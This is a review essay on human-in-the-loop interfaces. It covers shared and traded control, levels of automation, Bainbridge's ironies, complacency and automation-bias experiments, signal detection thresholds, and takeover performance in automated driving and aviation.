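# Human-in-the-loop interfaces: does coupling people more closely to automated systems improve or weaken human control?

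## Ways of joining a person to an automated system, and what counts as control

A human-in-the-loop interface is the set of displays, controls and rules through which a person takes part in the work of an automated system. In the strict sense, a system has a human in the loop when it needs a person's input or approval to act. People also use the phrase more loosely for anyone who watches a machine and can step in. Drivers, pilots, surgeons and plant operators work through such interfaces, as do people who approve the actions of AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf). The designs vary considerably in coupling, which means how often, quickly and directly the person's actions and the machine's affect each other. Designers usually include the person to catch the machine's mistakes, so the practical question is whether closer coupling helps people do that.

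### One task, five arrangements

The work of keeping a car in its lane can be divided between person and machine in several ways. A driver steering by hand repeatedly sees the car drift, turns the wheel and watches the effect, mostly without thinking about it. A lane-departure warning system tracks the painted lines with a camera and buzzes the wheel when a tyre comes close to one, but the driver still does all the steering. With a motor on the steering column, the car can push the wheel toward the middle of the lane while the driver is holding it, so the combined force of driver and motor determines where the car goes. A more capable system steers alone while the driver watches, until the driver grabs the wheel or a chime signals that the software has reached its limits. In a driverless car, the passenger picks a destination and has no steering controls.

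The standard names for the intermediate arrangements come from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate remote vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed, and distinguished two ways of dividing the work. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times, handing it over from one to the other.

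When a motor pushes on the steering wheel as the driver turns it, the driver and the machine share control. This is called haptic shared control because both apply force to the same device. Control can also be shared without a common device through input blending, in which software combines the person's command with the machine's own before anything moves. A car that steers alone until the driver takes over uses traded control. Automatic emergency braking is also traded control, but the machine takes over from the driver.

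While the machine has the task, the person exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals and monitoring. In SUPERMAN, a 1970s manipulator system from the same MIT laboratory, the operator taught a robot arm to grip a nut, turn it half a turn and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt and the program repeated. Once the arm had been taught, the operator could start the whole job with one button and interrupt it with a stop button or by pulling on the control stick. But the remote arm had moved while the program ran and the stick had not, so they no longer matched, and someone had to line them up before manual control could resume. A driver who takes back the wheel after ten minutes of watching faces a similar mismatch mentally.

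Warnings do not count as shared control, because the person still makes the decision and carries it out alone. The flight computer that keeps an aerodynamically unstable fighter jet in the air does not count either, because no pilot could do that job unaided, so there is no task to share. One car can combine shared and traded control. With a motorised steering wheel and adaptive cruise control, which holds the distance to the car ahead, the driver shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed.

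### Which part of the task, and how much of it

Sharing and trading describe when the person and the machine work, but not which part of the job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In lane keeping, the stages are finding the lines, working out how soon the car will cross one, selecting a correction and turning the wheel. A warning system automates the first two stages and leaves the driver to choose a correction and steer, while a car that steers itself automates all four.

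Parasuraman and colleagues meant this model as a tool for designers. A designer chooses which stage to automate and to what level, asks how that choice would affect the operator's workload, awareness, checking habits and skill, and then weighs the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

The idea of levels goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale. Two neighbouring steps in the middle matter for anyone who signs off a machine's decisions. At the lower step, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the next step up, it carries out the action unless the person vetoes it in time. The screen might look almost the same in both cases, but if the person isn't paying attention, the action goes ahead only under the veto rule.

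The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their colleague David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and they want research to move away from artificial laboratory tasks. Their doubt about the models is a fair objection to using the model to predict behaviour, but a weaker one to using the four stages to describe what a given machine does.

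### Four things that closer coupling can mean

Some recent work aims for closer coupling. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for instance, looks for the optimal coupling of human and machine information processing, while acknowledging that coupled systems can differ greatly in autonomy and control. The term "coupling" comes from systems engineering. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026), a taxonomy of software models that mirror physical systems, describes coupling in that field as how much components depend on each other, how directly they connect, how often they exchange information and whether feedback loops join them.

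For a person and a machine, it helps to pull apart four changes that all go by the name of tighter coupling:

- The two exchange signals more often.
- The delay between one party's action and the other's response gets shorter.
- The physical contact becomes more direct, as when a motor acts on the wheel in the driver's hands.
- Each adjusts more to the other's behaviour.

A designer can make any of these changes without the others. None of them by itself gives the person more authority, meaning how far the person's input determines the outcome when it conflicts with what the system would do.

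A person can have frequent updates, short delays and direct physical contact with a system and still have little control over it. A screen that refreshes sixty times a second but has no stop button gives its viewer no control, and the approval and veto rules can use the same number of messages while giving a person different kinds of control. In a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, the electronics can transmit the driver's movement almost instantly while the software limits how far the road wheels turn. Direct contact can even reduce the driver's authority. Someone holding a motorised wheel feels every correction, but if the motor can push harder than the driver, it can override their steering.

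Control is harder to judge when the person and the system adjust to each other. For example, lane-keeping software may learn where in the lane a driver prefers to be, while the driver learns to stop resisting its corrections. The two then rarely conflict, but the lack of conflict doesn't show whether the driver or the software adjusted more.

*Cognition spaces* (2026), a theoretical paper on natural and artificial cognition, maps human-AI pairs using separate axes for the depth of exchange and the degree of human feedback control. A pair can change greatly on one axis without changing on the other. A person can also keep authority over a system when the coupling is loose. According to *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026), designers can separate authority over sensing from its execution. For example, a remote operator might decide what a camera should look at while software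 points it. This works only while the person's intentions, the machine's actions and the feedback to the person stay matched, according to the same paper.

Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, explain shared control with the example of two people carrying a table. If a plain wagon replaced one of them, it would help with the load but control nothing, whereas a robot that senses obstacles and tries to avoid them would share control with the remaining person. They treat authority as a prerequisite for exercising control. They also allow that two partners holding the table can share control without cooperating much, for example if one is unpredictable or they have no way to settle a disagreement.

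### Control as a chain

The authority to overrule an automated system is not enough for control either. A driver who is asleep does not control the car, even with the authority to overrule it at any moment. Flemisch and colleagues define having control as influencing a situation so that it develops the way the controlling party prefers. To have control when the automation is wrong, a person working alongside it must notice the error, judge it correctly, act in time, and have the action take effect.

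Work on the oversight of AI has arrived at similar lists. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) names four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (the overseer knows that the risk exists and which action would help), self-control (the overseer can carry the action out) and fitting intentions (the overseer wants to). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, and divides monitoring into three parts: whether the relevant cues are available, whether the overseer detects them and how the overseer interprets them. The four-link chain includes most of these elements, but it assumes that the person wants to fix the error, which may not be true of someone whose pay depends on throughput.

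Given that the machine has made an error that matters, the chance that the person corrects it is a product:

P(correction) = P(notice) × P(judge correctly, given notice) × P(act in time, given both) × P(action takes effect, given all three)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A car is steering itself when its software locks on to the wrong painted line without warning the driver, which is a silent failure. A driver who notices the drift judges it correctly 95 per cent of the time and then acts in time 95 per cent of the time, and the car responds to the wheel 99 per cent of the time. But the car has driven well for months and the driver has stopped looking closely, so the chance of noticing is only 20 per cent. The chance that the driver corrects the car's course is therefore 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 18 per cent. Making the other three steps perfect would raise it only to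 20 per cent, while raising the chance of noticing to 50 per cent would raise it to about 45 per cent.

The "given" in each term matters because the links are not independent. For example, a driver who notices late has less time to act. An experiment that sounds an alarm and times the response tests the later links, but the alarm almost guarantees that people notice, so the experiment provides little evidence about silent failures.

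The formula also counts only half of what a good overseer does, since a person could catch every error by blocking everything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine gets one action in a thousand wrong and its overseer wrongly stops 2 per cent of the correct ones. The overseer then intervenes needlessly about twenty times for each error the machine makes. A measure of oversight has to include both how well the person catches errors in time and how well they leave correct actions alone.

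More human authority is not always safer. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability theory to support machine-initiated trading of authority, in which the machine switches control between itself and the person. The idea is most plausible when the person has too little time to respond, for example half a second before a collision.

Closer coupling can therefore strengthen or weaken any link. A motor on the steering wheel might help the driver notice a bad correction by feel, but if it is too strong, it will also stop the driver's response from taking effect.

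### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that automation damages several links at once comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with designers, who tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system, though designers' own errors can be a major source of operating trouble. They still leave the operator every task that they could not work out how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of jobs that nobody has thought much about supporting. These jobs nearly always include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

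Monitoring goes badly partly because people cannot do it for long. Vigilance studies have shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

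A worse problem is that the plant uses a computer because the computer does the job better than the operator. If it weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak for the task, it is also a poor standard for checking the computer's decisions. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring an impossible task.

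Taking over is no easier, because the skills it requires fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. The difference depends on fine timing, which an expert can lose after long monitoring. The operator then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people best recall what they use often, and they build this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

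Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone called in to rescue an automated plant doesn't have that time, and something is already wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual and a lighter workload. The work is also dull despite its responsibility, and it gives operators little chance to build the skills they need. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

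The argument covers the links in the chain where a person must notice a problem, judge it and act in time. Operators struggle to stay vigilant, they monitor a computer that outperforms them, and when they have to act, their skills are stale and they have no feel for the current state of the plant. The argument hardly touches the last link, because the operator in her plant usually has full authority and the controls work. She concludes that automation leaves people with a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

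She suggests remedies and describes their limits. For monitoring, she recommends alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms, although too many flashing red lights will confuse people. Displays can show target values, but nobody will watch them if failure is very rare, and a computer that can generate the targets could do the monitoring itself. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. The automation should therefore check for unusual movements in the variables it regulates, and it "should fail obviously". Where operators must check individual decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

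The simplest remedy for takeover problems is automatic shutdown where stopping is easy and inexpensive, but some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot stop. If a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic and reliable. Bainbridge says the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. With slower failures, heavily practised manual responses can gain time. To maintain operators' skills, she suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so training has to teach general strategies. The most successful automated systems rarely need human intervention, so they may need the most spending on operator training.

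Three decades later, Strauch (2017), in a paper also titled *Ironies of Automation*, judged that the problems were still unresolved. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, cited an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic controller. This result supports the central step in the 1983 argument, that being in the control loop helps people notice errors.

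The last part of Bainbridge's paper looks at ways to keep the person in the loop with help from the computer. The evidence she had was mixed. Ephrath and Young had found that manual control gave better performance on a single control loop, but an autopilot gave better performance in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study by Ephrath, computer aid made the whole system perform worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

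## Why people check reliable automation less

People have to notice an automation error before they can correct it, and they have little reason to look for errors when a machine rarely fails. Their attention fades over a long watch, other work competes for it, and a run of good results makes checking seem unnecessary. When they notice something odd, they may also want more evidence than before to call it an error. These effects have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

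### Fading attention, competing work and trust

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching goes back to Mackworth (1948), who had people watch for rare, unpredictable signals in the Clock Test. Psychologists call the decline in detections over a long watch the vigilance decrement. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a theoretical commentary with no new measurements, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible. If they are right, better motivation cannot fix a design that needs someone to watch without a lapse.

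Most operators also have other things to do. Looking at a gauge that has been normal all day takes time away from a radio call that needs an answer now, so even an alert person may stop looking at the gauge within minutes. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton proposed a different explanation, malleable attentional resources theory, in which a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit a lighter workload. Designers should give operators fewer other tasks if those tasks draw attention away from the machine, but more to do if a light workload shrinks attention.

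People base their trust in a machine on its record. After 200 correct results in a row, a person has good reason to believe that errors are rare, but a machine with a 1 per cent error rate still has about a 13 per cent chance of producing such a run. The run is also poor evidence of how the machine will perform in conditions it has not yet met. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether that failure was the first or second they had met. The failures affected people more than the periods of reliable operation did, but people who use a very reliable machine seldom see it fail.

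### How rarity raises the bar for reporting an error

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell errors from correct outputs and the amount of evidence the person wants before reporting an error. Suppose a number represents how wrong each output seems to the person. These numbers form a bell curve centred on 0 for correct outputs and a bell curve of the same width centred on a higher value for errors. The person's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The person reports an error whenever the number exceeds a threshold, called the response criterion. Because the curves overlap, any threshold will let some errors through and flag some correct outputs.

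If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, and the person wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best threshold is:

threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p]

The last term is zero when half the outputs are wrong and grows as errors become rarer. These are the results for a person with a sensitivity of 2:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best threshold | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly flagged |
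|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The share of errors caught falls from 84 to 10 per cent, even though the person's ability to tell good outputs from bad stays the same. Raising the threshold for flagging an output is still the right choice if the goal is to make few mistakes. Among 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, a person with a threshold of 1.0 would catch 84 errors and wrongly flag about 1,570 correct outputs, while the same person with a threshold of 3.3 would catch about 10 errors and wrongly flag about 5.

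That standard treats a missed error and a needless stop as equally bad, which they rarely are. If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, this exactly offsets the rarity of errors in the last row, and the best threshold returns to 1.0. So the shift damages oversight when people adjust to the error rate but not to the stakes. This could easily happen where the overseer suffers the consequences of every needless stop but somebody else suffers those of the misses.

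Closer coupling, in the sense of more frequent exchanges with the machine, does not change the error rate people face. The rate is the same whether they approve outputs one at a time or review them in a batch.

When danger is rare, most of an alarm's warnings can be false. If an alarm had the sensitivity and threshold in the first row of the table, and only 1 per cent of the situations it screened were dangerous, about 95 per cent of its warnings would be false. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, name false alarms as a common reason why people neglect automation, and observe that designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. A tired person monitoring the system can therefore come to ignore an alarm that was added to help them.

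The theory also helps explain the vigilance decrement. According to the online reference page *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, Parasuraman found in 1979 that people lose sensitivity over a long watch only when the task loads their memory and presents events rapidly. If detections fall while sensitivity stays the same, the criterion must have become stricter. But this analysis assumes that the person looks at the output, and someone who never looks has no sensitivity to its errors, whatever their criterion.

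### Experiments with imperfect aids

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people become worse at catching automation's failures when its reliability is constant. Forty people used a desktop flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, and switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes for the others.

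After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected its failures substantially less well than people using automation whose reliability varied. Since the constant condition included both reliable and unreliable routines, predictability seems to matter as well as a good record. In a further test, when participants had only the monitoring to do, they caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This supports the idea that competing work draws attention away. It fits less well with the idea that a light workload reduces attention, although half-hour sessions may be too short to show the effects of monitoring for a whole shift.

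*Automation*, Skitka's report on work for NASA, compared people with an automated aid to people without one. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

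The silent failures tested for errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, while students without it missed 0.18. The wrong instructions tested for errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid without checking other evidence, or despite that evidence. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although one look at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake.

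The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They were right on 83 of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and on between five and six of the twelve that it didn't. Their errors on the first group almost cancelled out their corrections on the second, so they scored about what the aid would have scored alone.

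Students' attitudes to responsibility explain these errors better than excessive confidence in the aid does. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had allowed them to off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent for announcing events and 82 per cent for giving correct instructions, when the real figure was 94 per cent for both.

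Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Neither adding a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid affected either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify the instructions did not reliably help either. Students who were taught how people come to make errors of omission and commission followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could verify. The explanation had no effect on missed events.

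Direct experience of failure can do more, though only for the kind of failure a person has experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 23 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers told all of them that the aid might fail. During training, half also saw it miss two of ten faults, while for the others it caught all ten. The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

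Students who had seen the aid miss faults during training looked up information about 19 times a minute while everything seemed normal, compared with 14 for students who had only heard a warning. When the aid first missed a fault, 18 per cent of the students who had seen misses failed to catch it, compared with 80 per cent of the warned group. By the second miss the gap had almost gone, because the warned group had learned from the first. Each group had only around ten people, so these percentages are rough, but the difference at the first miss is large.

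The same training did not help people catch false diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74 per cent of all participants ordered the wrong repair when the aid misdiagnosed the last fault. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which people who met false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail, so training would have to include failures of each function.

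Requiring a person to carry out every action gives them authority over it but does not make them check it. In both of these simulations, the aid could only make recommendations, and the students had to press the buttons or send the repair orders themselves. They were strictly in the loop, but most of them still passed on the aid's mistakes.

### Complacency and automation bias as one problem of attention

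Researchers have studied these failures under two names. Work on monitoring has mainly used "complacency", which means checking a system less than its real failure rate warrants. Work on decision aids has used "automation bias", which means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed both literatures and argued that attention is central to both failures. When people have several tasks, they give less attention to the one the machine handles, so they may miss a fault it does not report or accept a diagnosis without looking at the readings behind it.

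Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and cannot be prevented by training or instructions. Training and instructions can still reduce the errors without eliminating them. Skitka's explanation of the errors cut the number of wrong instructions that students followed by about a third, and exposure to missed faults made a large difference in the spacecraft simulation. A general reminder to be careful, which is the easiest remedy for organisations to apply, has the weakest record.

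The attention account explains some errors less well. In the spacecraft simulation, about a fifth of the people who ordered the wrong repair had first called up every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They may have looked at the readings without taking them in, or they may have understood them and decided that the aid was more likely to be right. If they understood the readings, they failed at the next step, which is judging the error correctly, and a display that drew attention to the right readings would not have prevented the mistake.

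Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists erroneous computer recommendations while they read mammograms. Accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, and the less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the bad advice. In aviation, however, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to errors of omission. One possible reason is that experts are better at recognising a wrong answer once they look at it, but may look less often because they have spent longer watching the machine be right. Experience would then help radiologists, who have the image in front of them, more than pilots, who have to decide to look at an instrument when nothing has prompted them.

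Results from cockpit-like simulations may not carry over to people who check a machine's advice at a desk. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* for lessons about office work. They observe that research in the field typically concerns perception and movement tasks, often in emergencies. The mammography result suggests that the problem also occurs in other tasks, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in an office. Vu and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment in which people may have intervened more often than they needed to because they felt that they contributed too little compared with automation that greatly outperformed them.

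### Whether complacency explains anything

Suppose that checking one output takes a minute and always catches an error, and that a missed error takes ten hours to repair. Checking every output then saves time only if the machine errs more than once in 600 outputs. If it errs once in a thousand, the sensible policy is not to check, but someone who follows that policy will miss every error and would look careless after an accident.

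Moray and Inagaki (2000) object that calling an operator complacent requires a standard of correct sampling, meaning how often an ideal observer would look at each part of the system. Even an ideal observer with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears, so a missed fault does not show that the operator looked too rarely. Calling the behaviour complacent is, in their words, "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance). Optimal sampling is also very difficult to define rigorously, as the aviation reference site SKYbrary notes in discussing air traffic controllers.

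In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that researchers have adopted as if it were a scientific explanation. They argue that folk models substitute one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, resist falsification, and get applied to situations they were never meant to cover. For example, it is circular to infer complacency from the fact that a controller missed a conflict and then to say that complacency caused the miss. Replacing "complacency" with "self-satisfaction", an example from SKYbrary, does not identify a mechanism either. Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the criticism to the whole field, which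 it argues treats variation in human performance as a liability although no system would work without it.

The best reply to the objection that complacency is a circular explanation is to measure checking separately from its outcome. Bahner and colleagues listed the readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis and recorded which ones each participant opened. During the first nine faults, when the aid worked perfectly, participants who later caught the false diagnosis opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who later missed it. Because this measure of complacency came before the error and predicted it, the explanation was not circular and could have turned out false. It did fail in one case, since the amount of checking did not significantly predict whether people would catch the first fault that the aid missed, though with so few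 participants only a strong relationship would have shown up.

This reply answers Dekker and Hollnagel's objection better than Moray and Inagaki's. The list shows what a full check involves, but not whether one was worth the time of someone who also had other duties. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply that missing standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and worked out which had the lowest. The best division was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from earlier research, people using automation of constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what should happen if a growing record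 of success makes people careless. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not account for the poor monitoring.

Neither objection removes the experimental effect. Whatever one calls the reason, Skitka's students missed far more of the same events when they had an aid. But the critics do undermine the inference that a person who misses a failure is at fault. To draw that inference, an investigator has to find out how often the operator checked, and how often someone with the same duties could have checked without neglecting those duties.

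## Losing track of the situation and taking back control

After noticing an error, someone who has been supervising a machine still has to take the controls, work out what is happening and bring the system to a safe state, often within seconds. Researchers call this a takeover.

### From the alert to a steady course

A driver might be reading messages on a phone while the car steers itself along a motorway towards a lane closed for roadworks. The takeover begins when a chime sounds or, if the software has failed without warning, when the driver happens to look up. The driver looks at the road, drops the phone and takes the wheel. The driver must then rebuild situation awareness by seeing the cones and the traffic, understanding that the lane is about to end, and anticipating whether the van behind will leave a gap. The driver chooses whether to brake or change lanes, begins the manoeuvre,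 watches how the car responds and keeps correcting until it is steady.

These steps overlap, and a driver may grab the wheel within a second but only later find out why the chime sounded. A car at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 100 metres in three seconds, so the driver may have little distance left in which to complete the later steps.

Most experiments time the early steps of taking back control. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers respond when they take over from automation. The average was just under three seconds, but studies of this kind usually stop timing when the driver first brakes, steers or touches the controls, so this figure doesn't measure how well the driver then controlled the car.

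Drivers took longer to take back control when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They also took longer when the request to take over was only visual, or when there was no request, than when it came as a sound or a vibration. Drivers who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment were faster. This makes the results harder to apply to real roads, where the first takeover may come after months of smooth driving.

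Urgent situations also produced faster takeovers, so a short takeover time is not always a good sign, because the driver may have had to act before understanding the situation. Where average times were longer, individual times also varied more, so a warning timed for the average driver would come far too late for some.

People can take back control faster if the system is already stable when it is handed over. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control at the last instant when it can still prevent a crash, flies the escape manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot with the wings level. Software that hands over because it cannot handle a situation cannot stabilise the system first, so the person has to deal with the problem as soon as they take over. Some designers prefer to avoid the handover by having driver and machine share the steering.

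Drivers' readiness when the alert comes is also uncertain. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on. Some found a poor level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Automation can improve awareness if the driver has a reason to keep watching, since it frees attention that steering would otherwise take. Cameras that track the driver's eyes are meant to supply that reason.

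### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who take over from a machine they have been supervising often perform worse than people who were doing the task by hand all along. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), published under its chief scientist Mica Endsley, describes these operators as out of the loop, meaning they are slow to detect a problem and then slow to diagnose it well enough to intervene. The report attributes this to low situation awareness, which arises because interfaces may give little feedback about the state of the system, people are poor at monitoring for long periods, and they process information less actively when a machine is doing the work.

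Testing this explanation requires a measure of awareness. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers freeze a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blank the displays and ask questions about the situation. A pilot might be asked for the current altitude (perception), whether there is enough fuel to reach the airport (understanding) and which aircraft will come too close in the next two minutes (anticipation). The researchers then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

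Freezing prevents people from looking up the answers, but it interrupts the task, relies on memory and can't be done on a real motorway. In the main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, people answer questions while they continue working with their displays in view. Researchers record whether the answers are right and how long they take. Someone who doesn't remember the altitude but knows exactly where to find it will do well on a live question and badly after a freeze. However, live questions add work and can direct attention to something the person had been neglecting.

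Endsley and Kiris (1995) used questions of this kind in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Their participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. Depending on the condition, the program did nothing, recommended a choice, acted with the person's consent, acted unless the person vetoed its choice, or decided and acted alone. Then the program failed, and everyone had to make decisions unaided.

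People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had been deciding for themselves, and they had lower situation awareness. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others, and their loss of awareness was mainly in understanding what those facts meant for the trip. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese-language review of research on flight decks, cites the experiment as evidence that moderate automation can make up for the awareness lost under full automation.

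Navigation was the participants' only task, so competing work cannot explain the result. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's flight simulations, people caught the automation's failures very efficiently when monitoring was all they had to do. Both findings can hold if people with time to watch can notice a failure but still not be ready to decide how to respond.

However, doing more by hand does not always increase awareness. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes an experiment by Hainley and colleagues in which 13 people flew a simulated lunar lander and switched between automatic and manual modes. The more control loops they had to close by hand after a switch, the higher their workload and the lower their awareness. When the workload was high, they lost track of fuel, altitude and terrain because the manual task absorbed their attention.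 Closer involvement in one variable can therefore make a person lose track of others, just when a takeover has made them responsible for several.

Awareness also depends on how the automation has been performing. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) found that drivers in a simulator were more aware in drives where the automation failed than in drives without errors, and more aware after seeing material about the risks. This fits the finding that students who had seen an aid miss faults checked it more often.

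### Whether better automation means a harder fall

If failures keep people alert, automation that fails less often should make them less alert. Endsley's review *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this the automation conundrum: as a system becomes more capable and reliable, its operators have lower situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when they need to.

A system has a higher degree of automation when the machine covers later stages of a task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or does more within a stage. According to the "lumberjack" hypothesis, a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

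In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base their case for the hypothesis on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A value of +1 means that the measure always rose with the degree of automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent trend.

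| As the degree of automation rose | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

All four trends are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the benefit in routine work was much more consistent than the drawbacks. Only five of the 11 experiments on awareness showed a loss; four showed no effect and two showed an improvement. In one of those two, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, more automation was associated with better awareness and higher workload. Ranks don't measure the size of any of these effects.

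The awareness figure has another weakness. Some experiments measured awareness directly, but the meta-analysis also counted missed faults and wrongly followed advice as signs of lost awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to circular explanations applies in those cases, because the errors that poor awareness is supposed to explain are also the evidence for it.

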